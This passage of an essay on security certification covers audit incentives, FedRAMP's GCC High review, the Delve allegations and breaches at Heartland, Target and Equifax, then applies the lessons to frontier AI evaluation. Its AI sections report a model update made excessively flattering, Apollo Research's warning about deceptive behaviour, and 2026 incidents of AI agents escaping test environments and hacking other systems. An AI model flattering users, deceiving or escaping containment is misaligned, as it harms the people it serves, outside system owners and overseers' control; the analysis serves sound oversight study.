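This history fits the model well, although much of the evidence on leniency is one expert's judgement rather than a measured failure rate. It also shows that who pays doesn't explain everything, since even a strict examiner does little good if the examination looks for the wrong things. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". That was true even though the early Common Criteria evaluations still resembled those under the Orange Book.

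### Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP combines an examiner paid by the vendor with reviewers paid by the government. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor, and often an agency that wants the service also reviews it. FedRAMP's own staff then check the results. In 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of how this worked for Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its Office services for sensitive government data. The investigation drew on internal memos, emails and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

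The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked for diagrams of the email service alone. After some months, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

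Microsoft paid its assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. FedRAMP knew this could discourage them from criticising a client, so it encouraged assessors to share concerns in private. A former reviewer said both firms admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information out of Microsoft. If so, the assessors told the government something they had left out of their official reports. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. ProPublica's account contains no evidence that Microsoft changed assessors to get an easier one.

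FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. The Justice Department's chief information officer then joined Microsoft in pressing for approval. Microsoft hired the official in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the decisions on GCC High. But the department had its own reason to want approval, because it already used the product and would have been responsible for that choice if something had gone wrong.

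A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for and repaired vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, subject to continued oversight and with a cover report warning of unknown risks. According to the team's summary, a refusal would have affected the agencies already using it.

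In the forum shopping model, users wait for the certifier's opinion before they decide. Here they could adopt the product during the review, and each new user made it harder for FedRAMP to reject it. Microsoft did not pay FedRAMP's reviewers, and they were apparently willing to be strict, but by the end they could no longer credibly threaten to reject the product.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions of the authorisation. It says FedRAMP never gave it the team's findings and had no standard for how the diagrams should look. John Bergin, who dealt with FedRAMP for the company, argued that because FedRAMP accredits the assessors, it should accept their answers or take the matter up with them. This is a fair criticism of a scheme that delegates an examination and then repeats it, but it is less persuasive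 if the assessors were privately saying they couldn't get the information they needed.

The government's reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was well or badly protected. Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist, told ProPublica that the process was "security theater", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, now says that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do that, so they rely on the vendor and the assessor it pays.

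### Delve

Delve sold compliance software and also arranged the auditors. An anonymous client known as deepdelver accused it of drafting the auditors' conclusions. The allegations against Delve come mainly from this client and remain disputed.

According to the client, Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, after the client mentioned a competitor. Delve also told the client that its customers had never failed an audit. A sponsor will find this reassuring, but relying parties should worry about an examiner that fails nobody. The client estimates that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months.

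In December 2025 an email told several hundred customers that Delve had left a spreadsheet open to the public. The spreadsheet linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. deepdelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Corporate Compliance Insights and others have described these as 493 nearly identical reports. The count doesn't establish that, because deepdelver searched for particular sentences and did not compare whole documents. Delve says the similarities come from standard industry templates, which could explain a shared sentence.

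Templates explain the test results less well. The files included 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of time. According to deepdelver, all of them stated that there had been no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers, so the auditor could not test the related controls. Any one company might truthfully report this, but it is very unlikely that all 259 could. Some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusions while the customer's description of its system was still blank.

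Delve's chief executive told customers that the claims were false, that the exposed files were drafts and that their audit reports remained valid. Delve has also called the allegations "misleading", according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*. If the files were drafts, auditors could have changed the text before signing, but deepdelver alleges that they approved it without real checks. Comparing signed reports with the auditors' own working papers would help settle the question.

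In the client's account, buyers also differed in how much they checked. Quite a few business customers accepted the SOC 2 report without looking at it. Others asked for the penetration test results or the latest risk assessment, and the client lost several deals because it could not answer them honestly. The client admits that it knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet about false answers to customers' questionnaires. These admissions make the client a less reliable source, but they also go against its own interest.

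The AICPA, whose criteria govern SOC 2, issued a notice in response to allegations about Delve, a compliance vendor. According to a summary by Lema, a commercial vendor, the AICPA promised to act against its members if auditors had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or failed to enrol in peer review, the system in which accountants inspect one another's work. Lema points out that new firms can sell reports for some time before their first peer review. The AICPA has also given reviewers guidance on the risks of SOC 2 work, and CertPro reports that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from 1 June 2026. These steps address the weakness described in the allegations, but they are not a finding that Delve or its auditors did anything wrong.

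The legal position is less clear. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed and that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve. Neither event proves the allegations. Inc. reports that three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms without waiting for a ruling.

### Reputation and accreditation

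Examiners and their supporters reply that sponsors pay for a certificate because relying parties believe it, so a firm that sells worthless approvals will soon lose its reputation and its customers. Accreditation adds a penalty for firms that sell them anyway. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that payment by the vendor "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional and contractual standards.

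FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have ended in the loss of its accreditation, because it thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. Anderson reports that insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates for locks and similar products as attacks improved. Insurers pay for many of the burglaries that happen when these products fail, so they have a reason to want accurate results. American laboratories seem more reluctant to withdraw certificates, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

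Reputation works only if people can connect a failure with the examiner who missed it. That is difficult when a breach happens years later, the report is confidential or all certificates look alike. Rejections would reveal a strict examiner sooner, but examiners often keep them secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives several reasons, including sellers' desire to avoid the stigma of failing. A rejected seller can then try a more lenient examiner without buyers finding out.

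Accreditation depends just as much on the accreditor's willingness to punish. The laboratories under ITSEC could have lost their licences, but none did. An accreditor that expels a large firm may have to explain all the certificates the firm has already issued.

### Who evaluates frontier AI models

Frontier AI companies have more control over their outside evaluators than most sponsors of security certificates do. They can usually decide which evaluators get access, what those evaluators see and how long they have. Most evaluators use only public information and products, so they don't need permission, but they can't check what a company says about its unreleased models or internal practices.

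Government institutes come closest to the Orange Book arrangement. In 2024 and 2025, institutes in Britain and the United States tested several models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Governments paid for the tests, so the institutes did not need to win companies' business. But the institutes had less power than the NSA's evaluators. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could still release its model, whereas US policy eventually required agencies that handled national security information to buy evaluated systems.

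METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it computing credits and free access to models. Not taking payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for early access, without which it could not test a model before the public uses it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it noted that it had done the work in a relatively short time.

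METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. OpenAI had given METR unusually good access in exchange for control over the text. The disclosure at least let readers take this into account.

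Companies do sometimes publish unfavourable findings from outsiders. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic included this advice in its system card and released a later version. In Lerner and Tirole's model, the examiner objected and the sponsor changed the product before users saw it. But readers learned of the objection because Anthropic chose to publish it, and they cannot know how often other companies have left out similar advice.

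If companies paid their evaluators, the evaluators would have more money for staff and testing, but they would also have an incentive to be lenient to avoid losing a customer. Payment from a common fund or from government would weaken that incentive, as long as the company could not refuse access to evaluators it found too strict. Those who rely on an examination also need to know how thorough it was, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels partly for this purpose.

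In the model, sponsors of attractive products can get by with friendly examiners and few concessions. Frontier AI companies sell products that millions of people already want, so there is reason to expect little market pressure on them to do more. Many customers adopt a new AI model on the day of its release, before most outside evaluators have had a chance to examine it. An examiner who reports serious problems after that is asking people to give up something they already use, as with GCC High.

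## What an examination covers and when: breaches at certified companies

Even a strict, independent examiner looks at only part of a company, on particular dates, and tests only some of what is there. Attackers can therefore break into a company that earned its certificate honestly, through a system that nobody examined, a control that stopped working after the audit, or an old flaw that every audit missed. Heartland, Target and Equifax all held security certificates when attackers stole huge amounts of data from them.

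### Scope, change and sampling

The sponsor usually decides what an examination covers, and it has a reason to keep the scope small because each extra system costs money to prepare and might fail. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson describes vendors in the Common Criteria scheme who might submit a device's startup code for evaluation but leave out most of the operating system. A small scope can also be good practice. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, mainly covers systems that handle card data, and a company that keeps those systems few and separate has less to defend. But the separation has to work, because an attacker can start from any computer that connects to those systems.

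An examiner's findings also go out of date. Staff leave, new flaws come to light in old software, and an engineer opens a firewall for a test and forgets to close it. Suppose a control has a 10% chance each month of lapsing without anyone noticing, and nobody checks it between annual audits. The probability that it still works is 0.9 after one month and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 after two. After a year it is

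0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

By the time the auditor returns, the control has more likely than not been broken for at least five months. A customer who relied on the certificate at the end of each month would find the control working 54% of the time. Checking and repairing it every quarter would raise that to 81%, and continuous auditing would raise it further.

Anderson notes that the Common Criteria cannot handle products that get monthly security patches, because re-evaluation is outside the scheme. A vendor therefore has to choose between selling a patched version that the laboratory never examined and selling the examined version with known flaws.

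Finally, examiners rarely check everything. In the earlier example of a rule about closing the accounts of departing staff, suppose 200 people left during the year, the company forgot to close 4 of their accounts, and the auditor checks 25 departures at random. The probability that the sample misses all 4 is

(175 × 174 × 173 × 172) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.58

The auditor is therefore more likely than not to report no failures, although an attacker needs only one open account.

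The odds can be much worse for flaws in software. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours will find about 10 of them. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 100,000, or a tenth of the total. The defender therefore has a 10% chance of having found any given one of the attacker's bugs, and about a one in ten billion chance of having found all 10. Anderson points out that real bugs are often related, so one repair can remove many of them. Even so, a long and expensive test can miss the flaw that an attacker uses.

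### Heartland, 2008

Heartland passes card payments from shops to the card networks, and by 2009 it was handling 4.2 billion transactions a year. Assessors approved by the networks had certified it under PCI DSS several times, most recently in April 2008. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) describes the breach at the company, drawing on a talk by its chief executive, Robert Carr.

In late 2007, attackers entered Heartland's corporate network through a web form written years earlier. The form had a common flaw called SQL injection, which lets a visitor pass commands to the database behind a form. The attackers spent almost six months hiding their activities and trying to reach the separate network that processed payments. Once there, they installed software that copied card numbers as the numbers passed through. These dates put the attackers already inside the corporate network when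 the assessors issued the April 2008 certificate.

Neither the annual audits nor Heartland's own monitoring had found the flaw. Even after the breach, when people knew something was wrong, a specialist investigator needed six weeks to identify the cause. But Carr said other thieves had used the same method many times in the preceding months, and he thought the hundred or so approved audit firms might have caught it if they had shared what they knew about attacks.

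Heartland is mainly an example of a flaw that examiners missed, though Carr also advised companies to give auditors a wide scope, because the attackers had reached the payment network from another network. As chief executive, Carr had an interest in stressing what the auditors overlooked, but the flaw was old enough that several audits in a row had a chance to find it.

Bank Systems & Technology reported that Heartland lost half its market value shortly after the breach and had spent more than $32 million by January 2010 on legal fees, investigations, settlements and reserves for possible fines. In August 2009 the US Department of Justice charged three people and said that more than 130 million cards had been affected at Heartland and four other companies.

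### Target, 2013

Target, one of the largest American retailers, obtained PCI DSS certification in September 2013. Attackers reportedly entered its network less than two months later, on 12 November. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from testimony, press reports and expert analyses, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation.

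The attackers first stole login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that could log in to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. The stolen details were probably for Target's billing system. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity besides a password (two-factor authentication) for remote access to payment networks. But the billing system was not technically part of the payment network, and a former Target manager said the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor.

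Public reports do not explain how the attackers got from there to the tills. A former member of Target's security team thought the contractors' portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. By 30 November the attackers had infected most of the tills with software that copied card details from memory. When the attackers installed more software to move the data out, Target's detection system raised urgent alerts, but staff did not act on them. The company learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

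Of the three cases, Target is the clearest example of a scope problem, because the strictest access rule did not apply to the system through which the attackers probably entered. Change over time is a less likely explanation, because in the example above, a control with a 10% monthly chance of lapsing would have an 81% chance of still working after two months.

The ignored alerts show another limit of certification. In September an assessor could confirm that Target had detection software and a procedure for handling alerts, but could not know how staff would respond to a particular alert in November.

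The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million Target customers. Target had reported costs of $61 million by April 2014, according to *The Target Data Breach*, a report for Congress (Weiss and Miller, 2014). In later accounts, the company put the total at about $290 million before insurance.

### Equifax, 2017

Equifax collects credit records on most adults in the United States and several other countries. Its ISO 27001 certificate covered its operations worldwide and went back to at least 2011, and it also went through PCI DSS certification every year. The breach involved all three gaps, and official investigations in several countries have documented it unusually well. The main events of 2017 were as follows:

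- **8 March:** The US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used on a website where Americans dispute errors in their credit records. A repair was available, and Equifax told its staff to install it within 48 hours.
- **10 March:** Intruders scanned Equifax's systems to see whether it had fixed the flaw.
- **13 May:** Attackers entered through the website. Employees had not installed the repair, and Equifax's only scanning tool had looked in the wrong place and reported no problem.
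- **May to July:** Over about 77 days, the attackers copied data from hundreds of database tables. Firewalls separated the databases from the website but let a wide range of queries through.
- **29 July:** Equifax renewed an expired digital certificate, a file that its monitoring equipment needed to inspect traffic. Staff could then see the suspicious traffic, and they contained the attack the next day.

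The attackers got in through a flaw that Equifax was warned about in March 2017, so an auditor who visited in 2016 could not have tested the company's response. The monitoring failure is harder to excuse. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) states that Equifax had let more than 300 digital certificates expire, and that the one needed to monitor the attackers' traffic had been out of date for 19 months. Senate investigators put the period at eight months. The ISO 27001 audits took place every year, so if the longer figure is right, at least one happened while Equifax could not see that traffic.

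The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Equifax Inc. and Equifax Canada Co.’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2019) reports that Equifax had left a database of Canadian card payments out of its PCI DSS certification, although industry rules require the certification to cover every system that handles card data. Attackers took data from that database.

Equifax's ISO 27001 audits relied on sampling. They covered sites in more than 13 countries, but the auditor, EY CertifyPoint, had not sampled the Toronto headquarters, where most of the Canadian subsidiary's security staff worked, since at least 2014. According to BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, a summary of a MarketWatch story, EY CertifyPoint had certified Equifax's processes for updating software and belonged to Ernst & Young, which also audited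 Equifax's accounts.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered ISO 27001 an appropriate standard and EY CertifyPoint well qualified, and said that a company could generally rely on an up-to-date certificate unless other evidence contradicted it. Equifax's Canadian subsidiary had such evidence. In December 2015, while the certificate was in force, outside testers tried to break into the group's network and found that it did not meet its security objectives. Its security was still inadequate a year later, and in July 2017, with the attackers already inside, the company had only partly fixed some of the high-risk flaws.

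The attackers took data on about 147.9 million people in the United States, 13.8 million in Britain and 19,000 in Canada, according to the *Final Notice* (2023) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The authority fined Equifax's UK subsidiary £11.2 million and called the attack "entirely preventable". In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with American regulators and states. Equifax reported in its *2020 Security Annual Report* that it had invested $1.5 billion in rebuilding its security and technology since April 2018, though some of that would presumably have been necessary anyway.

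### Was any breached company compliant?

In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies. Ellen Richey, then Visa's head of enterprise risk, said that month that nobody had yet found a breached company that was complying with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. Verizon, which investigates breaches and audits companies under the standard, made a similar claim about ten years of its own investigations in its 2015 report on PCI compliance.

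The claim depends on two meanings of "compliant". It can mean that an assessor has certified a company, as assessors had certified Heartland and Target, or that the company meets every requirement at a given moment, which is what the card industry means after a breach. Banks and others that rely on a company's compliance can see only the certification. In the summer of 2008, a bank that wanted to know whether Heartland was safe could rely only on its certificate, which Visa withdrew some months later.

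Investigators also look much harder after a breach than assessors do before one, because they know that somebody got in and can search until they find out how. PCI DSS requires companies to protect their websites against common coding flaws, fix known vulnerabilities and monitor their networks. Almost any successful attack will reveal a failure in one of these, so the breach itself becomes evidence that the company was not compliant. If every breach counts as the company's failure to comply, no breach could ever show that the standard is too weak.

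The claim would still be informative if companies that had not been breached usually passed an equally thorough investigation, but that seems unlikely. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, count 79 detailed items under the standard's 12 requirements. If each item had a 1% chance of lapsing in any month, independently of the others, and nobody repaired the lapses, the chance that a company still met all 79 would be 45% after one month and less than 1% after six. On these assumptions, an investigator who picked certified companies at random would also find nearly all of them out of compliance.

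The card industry can fairly reply that its standard requires companies to comply all year, and that an assessor can only attest to what was true at the time of the assessment. Companies do let their controls lapse. Verizon's 2015 report found that fewer than a third were still fully compliant less than a year after passing, which is close to the 28% in the example of a single control. The failures that investigators find are also often serious, and several of those at Equifax could be recognized without hindsight. Carr, whose company had the most reason to complain, called PCI compliance a minimum standard and said that most companies do much more than it requires.

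Withdrawing a certificate after a breach is also sensible, because it warns people who rely on it. Equifax told investors in its 2017 annual report that it had temporarily lost some of its ISO and payment card certifications because of the breach, and that some customers' contracts required them. It therefore had a commercial reason to fix the problems, and it now says it has regained all of its certifications. Withdrawal misleads only when the industry uses it to defend the standard's record. A fair record would count every breach at a company that was certified at the time, and compare the rate with that of similar companies without a certificate.

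### Testing the scanners and the standards

Rahaman and colleagues tested part of the card industry's system directly. All but the largest merchants can typically show compliance by filling in a questionnaire themselves and undergoing a quarterly scan, in which a commercial service probes their website over the internet. The researchers built a working online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. The card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29.

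They then bought or tried six scanning services, four of them approved by the card industry's standards council. After each scan they fixed only what the service required, then ordered another scan to see whether the shop would pass. The flaws left at the end show how insecure a shop could be and still be certified.

| Scanning service | Listed price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
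|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified a shop that still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. None found either of the shop's two SQL injection flaws, the kind that had let attackers into Heartland. The limits of remote scanning may explain the missed flaws, but some services chose to certify the shop even after finding a database open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure.

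Price did not reliably indicate how strict a scanner was. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment and produced the same results for a sixth of the price. Some of the services forbid customers to publish comparisons, so merchants could not easily have learned this, and Rahaman and colleagues did not name the services.

The researchers next wrote a gentler scanner that would not disrupt working websites and ran it on 1,203 live shops. It found at least one violation of PCI DSS on 94% of them and a violation serious enough to disqualify the shop on 86%. These results are the nearest thing to a comparison group for the card industry's claim about breached companies. If most shops would fail an outside check on an ordinary day, it means little that breached ones fail after a long investigation. The comparison is rough, however, because the researchers measured whether sites met the standard, not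 which of them held certificates, and did not test the on-site audits that large companies such as Heartland and Target go through.

The standard itself can also be inadequate. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens and colleagues examined three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They found 148 security problems, of varying severity, that could arise even if an organisation followed the standards to the letter. Experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

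Some of those problems would disappear if organisations used judgement instead of treating the standard as a checklist, but the experts said this was common practice. Stevens and colleagues also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard to the people who maintain it. Such a flaw can affect every organisation that follows the standard until the next revision, whereas a software company can fix a flaw in its product once somebody reports it.

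### What testing at release leaves out

Frontier AI companies publish most of their safety evidence when they release a model. A system card describes a particular version, with particular safeguards, at about the time of its release, so it leaves gaps like those in a security audit.

Such testing often excludes much of what a company does with its models. Before release, staff may use a model to write code or run experiments, sometimes with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than customers will have. Training can be risky too, because companies now train models on tasks that use real software tools. Outsiders learn little from a report on the finished product about whether the company kept earlier versions under control.

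Models also change after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that its test results had looked good and that it had no specific test for flattery, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Even without an update, a model that was safe when it could only answer questions may not be safe once a customer connects it to email, a bank account or a company's servers.

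Rare failures are the AI equivalent of the items that an auditor's sample misses. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the company tests it in 10,000. The probability that the tests reveal nothing is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If customers have a million conversations a day with a model, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times a day. Anderson cites a rule from engineers of safety-critical systems that a system has to run for about a million hours in testing before anyone can expect a million hours between failures. Anderson adds that one can infer very little from a test result about how a program will perform in a different environment. AI companies can generate test conversations much faster than an auditor can inspect accounts, so they can considerably reduce the gap between testing and use, but only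 for situations they think to test.

### The containment incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters mentioned these disclosures in December while covering a Bloomberg report. The incidents happened during testing, so an examination of the finished model would have been too late to prevent them.

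On 20 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause, announced on 18 August, of some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

A test environment is supposed to keep a model away from outside systems, much as Target's network was supposed to keep a contractor away from its tills. Companies test what a model does inside that environment, but those tests do not show whether the environment is secure. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, does not show this either, because its auditors check a company's procedures rather than whether the environment could contain a capable model.

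OpenAI's new measures address some of these gaps. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment, so a lapse is less likely to go unnoticed for months. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. Examination therefore covers internal use too, though a model or its tools could still change between reviews. This is OpenAI's own description, and outsiders would have more assurance if an independent examiner could report on the reviews.

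The European Commission may soon test how much of this earlier period the law covers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since 2 August the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

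Some lawyers argue that these powers do not cover the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption makes sense because a university or start-up should not need a regulator's approval for every experiment, and an unreleased model ordinarily affects nobody outside the laboratory.

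That last assumption fails when an agent hacks somebody else's system. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from development as well as from use. The companies could reply that an accidental escape is not a real-world test, and that the duties apply to a model only once it is on the market. If that reading prevails, the Commission could examine the models that Europeans use, but not the training and testing during which later models escape.

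## Improving the measure without improving safety

Even an examiner who looks at every relevant system at the right time has to decide what to count. Nobody can directly observe how well a company will withstand future attacks, so examiners count things that usually go with good security, such as completed training courses, installed software patches and passed tests. Once contracts depend on the count, companies look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may not improve security.

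### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British attempts to control the money supply, observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A small model shows how this happens. Suppose a company's audit score is S + G, where S is its actual security and G is anything that raises the score without improving security, such as well-written documents. If S and G are unrelated, the share of the differences in scores that comes from differences in security is

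σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_G²)

where σ_S and σ_G are the standard deviations of S and G, which measure how much companies differ in each. Before anyone rewards the score, companies might differ widely in security (σ_S = 10) and only a little in presentation (σ_G = 5). Security then accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the differences in scores. Once customers demand high scores, some companies hire consultants to polish their documents and others don't. If σ_G rises to 20, security accounts for only 100/500, or 20%. The average score has gone up and no company has become less secure, but a customer now learns much less from the score.

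Security can also get worse, because work on the score takes time away from repairs. If an hour of repairs adds one point to both security and the score, while an hour of paperwork adds three points to the score alone, a manager whose bonus depends on the score will choose paperwork.

Some measures are hard to improve without improving security. A company that wants an outside scanner to find fewer unpatched servers will mostly have to patch them. Password age and training completion are much easier to improve without making the company more secure.

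### Password expiry

For decades, many organisations made their staff choose new passwords every one to three months. The practice began when cracking a password could take months, so a regular change might replace the password before an attacker cracked it. It was also meant to lock out anyone who had already stolen a password. Auditors could check compliance by reading a single setting.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) published what they believed was the first measurement of whether required password changes kept thieves out. They obtained about 51,000 passwords, stored in scrambled form, from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a new password every three months. The accounts gave access to email and payroll, so users had good reason to choose carefully. The researchers cracked about 31,000 of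 the passwords and studied the 7,752 accounts where they had cracked at least one password that the user later replaced.

They then simulated an attacker who knows an old password and wants a later one. Their program tried the small edits people make when a system forces them to change their password, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", capitalising a letter or moving a number to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to find which edits worked most often, and the program tried those first on the remaining fifth.

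With up to three edits in a row, the program found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. A thief can guess that freely only with something to test the guesses on, such as a stolen encrypted file. Login pages usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program could still break into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

Strong passwords did not reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into five groups by estimated password strength, the program broke 54% of the weakest group and 22% of the next, but 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest. They suggested that people who put effort into one good password may be unwilling to invent another.

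These figures probably overstate the problem for the university as a whole, because the sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the researchers could not crack. The rule also had some value, since the program failed on the other 59%. But when passwords change every 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment has an average of 45 days to use it, long enough to copy a mailbox. The researchers could not test the complaint that frequent changes push people towards simpler passwords, because they had no comparable data from a system without expiry.

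The rule lasted partly because people took its existence as evidence that it worked. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the FTC, asked the agency's social media staff why it was advising the public to change passwords often. According to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*, they replied that it must be good advice because the FTC made its own staff change theirs every 60 days. Cranor raised this with the agency's chief information officer, who asked for research, and she supplied the 2010 study.

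In its 2017 guidelines on digital identity, NIST, the US standards agency, reversed its position and advised organisations to stop requiring regular password changes and to force a change only when there was evidence that the password had been compromised. The 2025 revision prohibits organisations from requiring regular changes.

PCI DSS has changed more slowly. It long required users to change their passwords every 90 days. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, the requirement has applied only where a password is the sole proof of identity, and even then a company can avoid it by continuously analysing the security of its accounts and adjusting access in response. This is a sensible compromise, because a stolen password is easiest to use when the account has no other protection. But a company that follows NIST's advice and does nothing else can still fail a PCI DSS assessment on this requirement,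 even though the study that undermined the rule is 16 years old.

### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software, usually through a link. Most large employers respond with an annual training course and with simulated attacks, sending staff a fake phishing email and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. Both produce convenient numbers for an auditor, the share of staff who finished the course and the share who clicked. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations buy training partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. The US health department recommends annual courses and monthly simulations for all medium and large healthcare organisations.

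Ho and colleagues analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the system sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups saw either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one tailored to the email that had fooled them.

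Employees in the four training groups clicked less often than those in the control group, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. If the ten emails are weighted equally, an attacker who sent 1,000 of them would get about 138 clicks from untrained staff or 120 from trained staff, and a single click can be enough for the attack to succeed.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. An employer that used the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. Some earlier studies found that clicks fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so Ho and colleagues could not rule out that the later emails were easier to spot.

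The trial also helps explain why the training had so little effect. In a typical month only about a tenth of employees clicked, so the rest saw no training page. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. Yet 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months, so people who avoided one email often fell for a later one.

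The annual course appeared to make no difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier. This part of the study was not randomised, but the course was compulsory and due dates depended largely on when employees had joined, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

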